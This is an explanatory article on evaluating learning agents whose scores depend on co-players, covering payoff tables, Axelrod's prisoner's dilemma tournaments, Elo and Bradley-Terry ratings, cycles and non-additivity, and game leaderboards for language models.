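# Evaluating learning agents whose performance depends on other agents

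## Why an agent among others has no score of its own

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something about its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (strictly, into probabilities over actions). Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Evaluation is simple in principle, since it only requires running the trained policy many times and averaging the returns. If two agents have learned the same single-player video game, the one with the higher average return plays it better.

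Average return stops working as a score once the environment contains other agents. A poker program's winnings depend on who else is at the table, and a trading program's profits depend on who else is bidding. An agent's co-players, meaning all the other agents in the game, whether opponents or partners, are part of its environment, so replacing one of them gives the same policy a different problem. If the co-players are still learning, the problem changes even without a replacement. An average return is therefore meaningful only if the co-players are specified. Most research on evaluating such agents proposes which co-players to average over, and the proposals often disagree about which agent is best.

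### The payoff table

Nearly all of these methods start from a payoff table, built by having every pair in a set of fixed agents play many matches. Each cell holds the average result of the row agent's matches against the column agent. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with versions of the Go program AlphaGo that differ in their components. Each version gets a row and a column, and its win rates over many full games of Go fill the cells. The table leaves out individual moves and describes a small game in which a player's only decision is which program to use. The literature calls this table a meta-game or an empirical game. A game with more than two seats needs an entry for every assignment of agents to seats.

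*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses a table of scores with agents in the rows and datasets or video games in the columns, and treats a task as another kind of player. This is reasonable because an average over tasks depends on which tasks are included, just as an average over opponents depends on which opponents took part. The main difference is that a video game stays the same, while the people who write or train opponents can change them in response to earlier results.

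*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of research built on payoff tables, stresses two limits of these tables. Their cells are noisy because they are estimated from a finite number of matches. They also cover only the agents that somebody entered, usually a small fraction of the strategies the real game allows, so an agent that no rival in the table can beat may still lose to a strategy outside it.

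### Games, best responses and equilibrium

The meaning of a good score depends on how the players' interests relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff, as when a restaurant pays two cooks equally based on how many dishes they serve together. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Wellman and colleagues use the textbook example "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get 3 and 2; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 and 3; and if they split up, both get nothing.

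Rock-paper-scissors is the easiest place to see the remaining definitions at work. Score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. "Always rock" is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure ones, and a real example comes from Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, who built a test population out of 43 programs from old programming competitions. One of these plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it:

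- rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 per round,
- scissors earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0,
- paper earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

Rock is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest against these co-players. But the pairing is not stable, since the other side could now gain by switching to paper. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player and possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing alone. For two players, (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every alternative a, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every alternative b, where u₁ and u₂ are the players' average payoffs. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both sides play each move a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture averages 0, so neither player gains by changing.

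In two-player zero-sum games, there are good reasons to call the equilibrium strategy the best agent. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe Nash equilibrium as widely accepted for these games, but they find it much less clear what optimal play means with more players or partly shared interests. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both players choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. An agent that always chooses Bach is playing its part in an equilibrium, but it scores either its full payoff or zero, depending on a partner it does not control.

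Even in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play is not the same thing as winning. Suppose an entrant meets a field of nine rocks and one scissors, and then a field with the numbers reversed. Its average score per opponent is:

| Entrant | Nine rocks, one scissors | One rock, nine scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Paper | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Scissors | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

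The strategy of always playing paper goes from first place to last without changing. The equilibrium mixture scores zero both times and wins neither. The same thing happens among the 43 competition programs, where a match lasts 1,000 rounds. Lanctot and colleagues measured an average of −610 per match for always-rock, 0 for the uniform mixture, and +288 for Greenberg, a program that predicts its opponent's next move from the history. Uniform play cannot lose on average, but it also cannot profit from an opponent that plays rock every round.

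### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known attempt to find a good strategy by having programs play each other dates from around 1980 and used a mixed-motive game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Repeating the game changes this because a player's move can affect how the other acts in later rounds.

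An agent's dependence on others also means that no strategy is best against everyone. Axelrod (1984) proves this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Let each move count w times as much as the move before it, with w below 1. Against a program that always defects, the best opening is to defect. Against a program that cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects forever, steady cooperation earns 3 per move, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting at the start earns 5 and then at most 1 per move, worth at most 5 + w/(1 − w). With these payoffs, cooperation is worth more whenever w exceeds one half. A player must choose its opening move before it has seen anything of its opponent, so no single strategy can open correctly against both programs.

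*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports a tournament that Axelrod ran to see which programs did well against opponents that informed people would submit. He recruited mostly game theorists, who sent 14 programs. Each program played a 200-round game against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a game, where unbroken mutual cooperation gives 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first, and the best of the others averaged only 401.

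Axelrod noticed that the order among those eight depended heavily on two programs that did badly themselves, which he called kingmakers. One was Downing, which finished tenth. It tried to estimate whether its opponent responded to its moves, and it began by assuming that the opponent did not, so it opened with two defections. Tit for Tat's replies steered it back to cooperation and earned 597 points from the match. Nydegger, which finished third in the tournament, got only 158 against Downing. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full payoff table, from which the scores without Downing can be calculated. Over the remaining fourteen opponents, Nydegger averages 509 points and Tit for Tat 498, so Tit for Tat would not have won the tournament without Downing.

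The second tournament shows the same dependence. Axelrod had found that Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first round had anyone entered it. He told the 62 contestants in the second round about this, and as he writes in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), they could design their entries around the earlier lessons. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats, which came twenty-fourth. Other contestants had concluded that a field full of forgiving programs was worth exploiting, and one of them submitted Tester, which defects on the first move and, if its opponent doesn't retaliate, soon settles into defecting every other move. Tester never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. While Tester alternates, it averages 4 points a move and Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5. Tester finished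 only forty-sixth, but it lowered the score of Tit for Two Tats. Tit for Tat, which Rapoport had entered again unchanged, won again.

Axelrod tested whether this second victory depended on the particular mix of entries. He built six hypothetical tournaments with very different weights on the various types of entry, and Tit for Tat won five and came second in the other. He also ran a simulation in which every program starts with an equal share of the population, and in each generation its share grows or shrinks in proportion to its average score against the current mixture. Tit for Tat led throughout. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. When those programs died out, Harrington lost its source of points, and by generation one thousand it was gone too. It had placed eighth in the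 original field, but that rank was a poor guide to how it would do once people stopped submitting losing programs.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for that field but limited how far it extends to others. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs (the 62 submissions plus the random one) running again. They replayed the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices and Axelrod's single run could have turned out differently. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate related strategy by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%. When the researchers added one outsider from a library of 209 other strategies, Tit for Tat came first in about 85% of cases, compared with about 61% with three outsiders and 75%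 with four. It is hard to displace from first place while the original entrants make up most of the field, which is not very surprising, as many of them were written with Tit for Tat in mind.

Tit for Tat ranks lower when the field changes more drastically. With all 272 strategies competing, Knight and colleagues found that the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and that most of the places above it went to strategies produced by automated training. In an earlier tournament with 176 entrants, reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions. Noise also lowers its rank. If each intended move has a 1% chance of flipping, Borufsen's program overtakes it even among the original entrants, though Knight and colleagues note that many authors would have written different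 programs had they expected errors.

Rapoport and colleagues instead tested the effect of the tournament's format. They kept the scores from the first tournament but split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and worked through all 756,756 possible draws. Tit for Tat won 11% of them, while the program that had come second in the original won 30%. This gap is weaker evidence against Tit for Tat than it looks, because the finals usually brought together nice programs, which all score close to 600 against each other, so a point or two often decided the title. Rapoport and colleagues also tried ranking programs by matches won. Tit for Tat then comes last with no wins, because it defects only in reply and so always ends a match either level or exactly 5 points behind. Whether that counts against it is debatable. Counting wins turns a mixed-motive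 game into a zero-sum one, and a program that always defects would never lose a match under that rule, however few points it scored. Still, an evaluator has to choose some criterion, and a program's rank can depend heavily on that choice.

### Four questions

Much of the argument over Tit for Tat comes from running together questions that have different answers.

1. *Who does best in this field?* This is the question a round-robin average answers. Tit for Tat is the answer for Axelrod's entrants and Greenberg for the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, and neither result carries over automatically to another set of opponents.

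2. *Who does best against the opponents that matter?* Nine identical rocks are arguably one opponent, and Harrington's victims were opponents that nobody would keep submitting. To answer this one, somebody has to decide how much weight each opponent deserves, by judgment or by a rule such as an equilibrium of the payoff table.

3. *Who loses least to a dedicated opponent?* Here the field drops out and the agent faces an adversary built specifically to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors the uniform mixture is perfect by this standard and always-rock loses every round. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good agent needs both a high average and this kind of robustness, and that neither measure is enough alone.

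4. *Who does well with strangers?* An agent may have learned to work smoothly with the partners it trained with and fail with anyone else, like a concertgoer whose friends all happen to prefer Bach. The test is to pair it with held-out co-players, which means agents or people that it never met in training.

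## Average skill: Elo ratings and the problem of cycles

The usual way to rank competing agents is to give each one a single number, estimated from its wins and losses. Arpad Elo devised the best-known such system around 1960 to rate chess players. AI researchers later adopted it for programs, and it is still standard. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), for example, compares planning algorithms in board games using BayesElo, a variant of Elo's system.

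### How an Elo rating works

Elo gives each agent i a rating rᵢ and turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted probability that i beats j:

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A player has a predicted 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, 76% with a lead of 200 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by ten. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone changes none of them, and somebody has to choose where zero lies.

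After each game the system corrects the ratings by a fraction of its error:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p̂ᵢⱼ)

Here S is 1 if agent i won, 0 if it lost and ½ if it drew. K sets the step size, and Elo's own updates correspond to a K of 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose an agent rated 1600 plays one rated 1400, with K = 32. The formula predicts a score of 0.76 for the favourite, so the favourite gains 7.7 points if it wins and drops 24.3 if it loses. If it wins 76% of such games, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If it wins 90% of them, it gains about 4.5 points per game at first, and the rating gap widens until it reaches 382 points, where the formula predicts 90%.

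With two agents the ratings can always match the observed win rate. With more agents they usually can't, because n ratings have to account for n(n − 1)/2 pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues prove where the ratings settle when an evaluator applies the updates to a whole payoff table at once. They stop moving exactly when, for every agent, the predicted win rates add up to the same total as the observed ones:

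Σⱼ p̂ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ for every i

Elo gets the sum of each row right, but individual entries can still be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, each move has one win and one loss against the other two, so its row sums to 1. With three equal ratings, Elo predicts ½ against each of the other moves, which also sums to 1, but every one of these predictions is wrong.

The row-sum condition also means that Elo ranks agents by average win rate when every pair plays equally often. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) describes that average as equivalent to assuming that each opponent is equally likely to appear. Elo improves on the average when the schedule is uneven, since an agent that loses narrowly to strong opponents can still earn a good rating. But it doesn't determine whether those were the right opponents to count, and an agent's rating rises if someone enters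 many copies of a rival it beats.

### Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each agent a positive strength γ and sets the probability that i beats j to γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). An agent with three times its rival's strength wins three games in four. Writing rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ turns this into Elo's formula, so the two make the same kind of prediction, but people usually estimate the ratings differently. Elo updates the ratings one game at a time, and recent games count for more. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once to find the strengths that make the observed results most probable, regardless of their order.

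Whether to use ratings that can drift or a batch fit depends on whether the players change. People improve and get rusty, so sites where people play need ratings that can drift. A trained agent with frozen weights stays the same, and Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, give this as a reason for rating language models with a batch fit.

A basic Elo rating also doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty. Glicko adds a rating deviation, which is large for a newcomer and shrinks as results come in, and Glicko-2 adds a measure of how erratic a player's results have been. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for matching players in online games, represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. An upset changes the estimate much more for a player with few games than for an established one. TrueSkill also handles games with more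 than two sides and games between teams, where it adds up the members' skills. Plomecka and colleagues note that the chess site Lichess uses Glicko-2, Board Game Arena uses a modified Elo, and Yucata keeps a separate TrueSkill rating for each game.

These refinements measure uncertainty better or use the data more efficiently. They still place players on a single line from weak to strong, so none of them can represent a cycle.

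### Why people keep using one number

A payoff table for 50 agents has 1,225 pairings, too many to take in at a glance. Fifty ratings are easy to read, need fairly few games, and also predict the results of pairings that nobody has played. A researcher who wants to know whether this week's version of a program is stronger than last week's often only needs to see whether its rating has risen.

Elo ratings also often predict results well. Most groups of agents range from poor to excellent, so most pairings have an obvious favourite that any sensible rating identifies. The predictions are less reliable for agents of similar average strength, which evaluators most want to tell apart, because these agents differ as much in style as in skill.

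### Two assumptions: no cycles, and gaps that add up

A table is transitive if, whenever A beats B more often than not and B beats C more often than not, A also beats C more often than not. Elo needs transitivity because a cycle would require A's rating to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's.

Elo also requires additivity, a much stronger condition than transitivity. The rating gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Adding rating gaps corresponds to multiplying odds. If A beats B in three games out of four and B beats C in three out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or in exactly 90% of their games. If A wins only 60% of them, the results are still transitive and the ranking is still clearly A, B, C, but no set of Elo ratings fits the results.

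This can lead to wrong rankings as well as less accurate predictions. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that have a clear order but that Elo ranks incorrectly. In one of these games, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time.

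| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

There is no cycle here, and only player 1 beats both opponents. But player 2 has the larger row sum because it beats player 3 so often, so Elo rates player 2 higher. The fitted ratings put player 2 ahead by 77 points and predict that player 1 wins only 39% of their games. In this family, the order is wrong whenever player 2's win rate against player 3 exceeds 3p − 1, where p is player 1's win rate. If player 1 wins 55% of its games, that threshold is 65%.

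Whether Elo is wrong here depends on what the ratings are used for. If opponents appear equally often and the aim is to win as many games as possible, player 2 is the better choice. If the aim is to predict the match between players 1 and 2, or to find the agent that nobody beats, Elo gives the wrong answer.

### Splitting a table into ratings and a remainder

Balduzzi and colleagues use a piece of mathematics called the Hodge decomposition to separate what ratings can explain from what they can't. The first step is to convert each win rate into the rating gap that it would imply on its own:

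aᵢⱼ = 400 log₁₀(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ))

The second step rates each agent by the average of its row, counting its entry against itself as zero. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the table. Subtracting them from the implied gaps leaves the cyclic part, whose rows all sum to zero.

Suppose three agents form a cycle in which A beats B 85% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. These win rates imply Elo gaps of roughly 300, 150 and 150 points. A's rating is then (300 − 150)/3 = 50, B's is (−300 + 150)/3 = −50, and C's is 0.

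| Pairing | Implied gap | Gap between ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +300 | +100 | +200 |
| B against C | +150 | −50 | +200 |
| C against A | +150 | −50 | +200 |

The remainder is a pure rock-paper-scissors game in which each agent has the same 200-point advantage over the next. The ratings alone correctly predict that A will beat B, but wrongly predict that C will beat B and that A will beat C.

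Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly, with no remainder, if and only if the implied gaps around every trio of agents (from i to j, from j to k and from k back to i) sum to zero. Here they sum to 600, and a third of that ends up in each pairing's remainder.

The name "cyclic part" is slightly misleading, because a table without any cycles can still have one. The sum is zero only if the gaps add up, and for the three players with the clear order, the implied gaps of 35, 511 and −35 sum to 511. The decomposition therefore assigns a remainder of about 170 points to each pairing, although player 1 beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3. A large remainder shows that Elo fits badly, but finding out whether there are cycles requires checking who beats whom.

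### Multidimensional Elo and three Go programs

Once the remainder is separate, it is possible to model it. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the rating and adds some further numbers for each agent. In the simplest version there are two extra numbers, x and y, and the prediction becomes

p̂ᵢⱼ = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The ratings here are in units of about 174 Elo points. Each agent's x and y define an arrow in a plane. The extra term is positive if agent j's arrow is less than 180 degrees anticlockwise of agent i's, negative if it is less than 180 degrees clockwise, and zero if the two arrows line up. Three agents with equal ratings and arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. With arrows of length 2, each agent beats the next about 97% of the time.

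The researchers tried this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and one other Go program, Zen. Three of these programs form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, but the value version won only 40% of its games against Zen. The last Elo column below comes from refitting Elo to these three programs alone.

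| Result | Observed | Elo, fitted to all eight | Elo, fitted to these three | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, and refitting doesn't help. The refitted ratings do satisfy the row-sum condition. The value version's observed win rates (0.70 and 0.40) and predicted win rates (0.43 and 0.67) both add up to 1.10. Multidimensional Elo predicts all three winners correctly. Across all eight programs, it cuts the error (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35.

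That improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Eight programs have only 28 pairings, and the model uses up to 24 numbers to describe them, so it should be able to reproduce the table it was fitted to. Bertrand and colleagues later ran a harder test, in which they hid some results and predicted them. The x and y values help to predict matches but don't rank the programs, so anyone who wants a ranking has to go back to r and accept what it leaves out.

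### How cyclic are real games?

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among the agents that people actually compare. In an influential paper, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that a game's strategies resemble a spinning top when arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, with the width of each level showing how many strategies there beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle because many styles have different strengths and weaknesses, and narrow again toward perfect play.

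Part of their argument is a proof that enormous cycles exist. The proof uses a set of strategies that each encode an identification number in their opening moves. Each strategy reads its opponent's number, checks a prearranged table to see which of them should win, and plays accordingly. As long as both results are still possible after the numbers have been exchanged, any pattern of wins and losses can occur, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can use about 180 points on its own half of the board to encode roughly 1,000 bits, and a player can always resign to produce the agreed result. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

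Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would enter such strategies in a tournament. The proof shows that the rules of a game don't prevent cycles, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur among players who are trying to win.

For that, they built payoff tables for nine games. Eight were small: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on 3×3 or 4×4 boards. For each of these, they generated about 1,000 agents from standard search algorithms, varying how far ahead the agents looked and the random seed that settled arbitrary choices. They also included agents that searched for ways to lose. The ninth table covered 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II.

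They introduced Nash clustering to measure the width of each level. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table and puts the agents it uses with positive probability into the top cluster. It then removes those agents and repeats with the rest. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster by itself, so a table without cycles or ties gives clusters of one. Rock, paper and scissors all fall in the same cluster.

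In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank toward both ends. This wasn't true of some games that theorists invented for study, such as Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Its clusters kept growing toward the top, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which battlefield gets the most troops. So the spinning top describes games that people enjoy and can get better at, and the researchers don't claim that it describes all games.

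It is less clear how far the finding extends to full-sized games. The boards are tiny, and the agents that try to lose were added partly to fill in the lower half of the top. Each new StarCraft II agent was trained to beat earlier ones, so the early agents look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues write that the shape reflects AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

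Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in people's games, using more than a billion game records from Lichess and another chess server. A table with a row for every player would be almost empty, so they grouped players into narrow bands of Elo ratings and treated each band as one strategy. Each table entry is the average score between two bands, over games with both colours. They then computed Nash clusters and counted the trios of bands that beat each other in a cycle. Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined, and were lower above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

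The method makes this evidence hard to interpret. Each band mixes thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle among three bands is not a cycle among three individual players. A band counts as beating another even if its average score is only slightly above zero, so chance can create cycles among neighbouring bands whose real strengths are almost equal. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can never produce a cycle. These gaps are presumably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, and may explain some of the narrowing there.

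They also suggest that cycles explain why so many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since improving at that level would mean learning to counter many different styles. The only evidence for this is that cycles are most common in the same range that has the most players.

### Transitive but not additive?

Bertrand and colleagues draw a different conclusion, although Czarnecki and Gidel worked on both papers. They argue that much of what looks like cyclic behaviour in real games is a failure of additivity. In that case a ranking exists, and the problem is the formula Elo uses to find it.

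Their alternative gives each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v. In the transitive case, where every v is positive, the prediction is

p̂ᵢⱼ = σ(vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The stronger player is always the favourite, so players can be ranked by strength. Consistency determines how reliably the favourite wins. A player with high consistency nearly always beats weaker players and nearly always loses to stronger ones, while a player with low consistency wins closer to half its games against any opponent.

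The new formula handles the three players that Elo misranks. With strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0 and consistencies of 0.1, 2.47 and 1, the formula gives player 1 a 55% chance of beating each of the others and player 2 a 95% chance of beating player 3. Player 1 has the highest strength, as it should. If Elo ratings fit a table of win rates exactly, the consistencies are all equal and the new formula reduces to Elo.

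The formula is a special case of σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ), with s equal to u/v. This more general form, which is also that of the arrow term in multidimensional Elo, can describe cycles as well as rankings. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a game of this form is either completely transitive or completely cyclic, apart from a borderline case. If all the arrows fit within one half of the page, the players can be ranked, and if the arrows point all the way round, every player belongs to one big cycle. Any table of win rates, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of such games, at most one of which can be transitive. The researchers therefore call the whole game transitive if its largest component is transitive.

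To test prediction, they took the payoff tables from the spinning-top study, hid 20% of the entries and had each model fill them in. Averaged over all the tables, their method had a smaller error than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers per agent. The advantage over Elo was greatest in games already considered cyclic, such as Blotto. In Connect Four and one version of Quoridor, adding more numbers didn't improve the predictions, and they have no explanation for that.

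They also applied the method to games between people. For chess, they used 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 played one rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main component was fully transitive. For StarCraft II, they used 1.7 million tournament games, and the result was less clearly transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. They conclude that both games are transitive, chess more so.

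I'm wary of reading this as a refutation of the spinning top. "Transitive" here means that the largest component is transitive, so the smaller ones can still contain cycles. Players rated above 2200 are near the top of the shape, where Czarnecki and colleagues also expect few cycles. The results fit together reasonably well if expert chess is mostly a matter of skill and club-level chess has more cycles, though nobody has shown this with individual players below expert level.

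The most recent evidence on trained agents comes from *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), in which agents learned the card game Exploding Kittens by playing against each other. In a round robin of 50 agents, the one that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won many games against weak opponents while others narrowly beat nearly everyone. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all trios formed a cycle. The figure would be 25% if coin flips decided who beats whom, so the order near the top is rather weak. Some of these cycles may be noise between almost equal agents, since luck plays a large part in the game.

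Ananda Kumar also found that the choice of training opponents changes which agents look strong. Agents that kept practising against a few fixed outside opponents were the hardest to beat for outsiders, which included a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But they finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents. No single rating could describe both results, because doing well against each group of opponents takes different skills.

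### Rating language models that play games

Public tournaments among language models mostly use the methods above. The largest effort is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched in August 2025 with chess. The launch included a knockout staged like a televised event, but Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking would come from an all-play-all with over a hundred matches per pair. A knockout decides a title in very few games, so one unlucky result can eliminate the best player. According to Chessdom, a chess news site, OpenAI's o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and xAI's Grok 4 came second with 1395.

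Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two Elo ratings in chess by February 2026. They also led in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, for which Game Arena uses an equilibrium-based rating instead of Elo.

In November 2026 Plomecka and colleagues described a combined leaderboard for ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and a word-association game for teams. They reduce each match to a win, draw or loss and fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the results, counting a draw as half a win. They weight each match by 1/N, where N is the number of matches in that game, so a quick game with 10,000 matches counts no more than a slow one with 1,000. They convert the strengths to the Elo scale, set the weakest model's rating to zero, and estimate the uncertainty by refitting the model to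 500 random resamples of the matches. Where the first move matters, models can also play the same random setup from both sides, which is essential in Four in a Row because the first player can always force a win.

Weighting each game equally keeps the fastest game from dominating, but it is still a choice about what to average. A model that excels at chess and plays poker badly can get the same combined rating as one with the opposite strengths. Plomecka and colleagues therefore keep a separate leaderboard for each game. They also had 15 researchers score how much each game requires each of six abilities, such as planning, handling uncertainty and reading other players.

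TextArena, an online collection of text-based games where models play each other and people, uses TrueSkill for its live ratings. Language models can lose these games by repeatedly making illegal moves or running out of time, which chess players seldom do. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates these failures from ordinary wins, draws and losses, using about 38,000 TextArena matches among 57 models in 30 games. It also rates each model on several skills instead of one. Two models with the same rating may need different improvements if one plays badly and the other plays well but often breaks the rules.

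Newer chess results show how much uncertainty a ranking can hide. chessbenchllm, a website that rates language models with Glicko-2 and uses conventional chess programs to anchor the scale, includes models released as late as November 2026. Its top language model is Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium reasoning setting, rated 2243 from 13 games, with a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro follows at 2178 from 18 games, with an interval from 1973 to 2384. These results don't establish which is stronger. Gemini 4 Carbon's high setting ranks below its low setting, at 2101 against 2150, but with a rating deviation of 241 points, that order means very little.

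Language models have clearly become much better at chess, but the difference between o3's 1686 and these figures does not measure a year's progress. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it, and these two lists used different opponents and different ways of linking their scales to human ratings.

Game Arena's bargaining game has another problem that more matches won't fix. The game is not zero-sum, so two models can both do well by reaching a good agreement or both do badly by failing to reach one. A win, draw or loss doesn't record how much the two earned together, which is also why Tit for Tat did so badly when judged by matches won.

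## Duplicate agents and tasks: Nash averaging

Adding copies of one opponent can change every agent's Elo rating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents. A beats B in 55% of their games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. There is no cycle, so the order is clearly A, B, C. Elo adds rating gaps, and the gaps between A and B and between B and C are too small to account for A's results against C, so its best fit predicts that A beats C in only 78% of games. With ten copies of B instead of one, that prediction falls to about 63%, although the results between A and C are unchanged.

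Elo's row-sum condition causes the drop. Each agent's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins, and with ten copies of B, most games are against B. Those games alone would put A about 35 points above B and C about 14 points below B, and this 49-point gap gives A a 57% chance against C. As more copies of B are added, the result between A and C counts for less, and the prediction approaches 57%.

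Copies of an agent can also change the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three then have the same Elo rating. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of C raises B's rating by more than 60 points and lowers A's by as much, because B usually beats C and A usually loses to it.

Duplicate tasks cause the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents, here called X, Y and Z, and three tasks. They then add a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third.

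| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variant of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The variant reverses the ranking, although it tests almost nothing that task 3 didn't test already.

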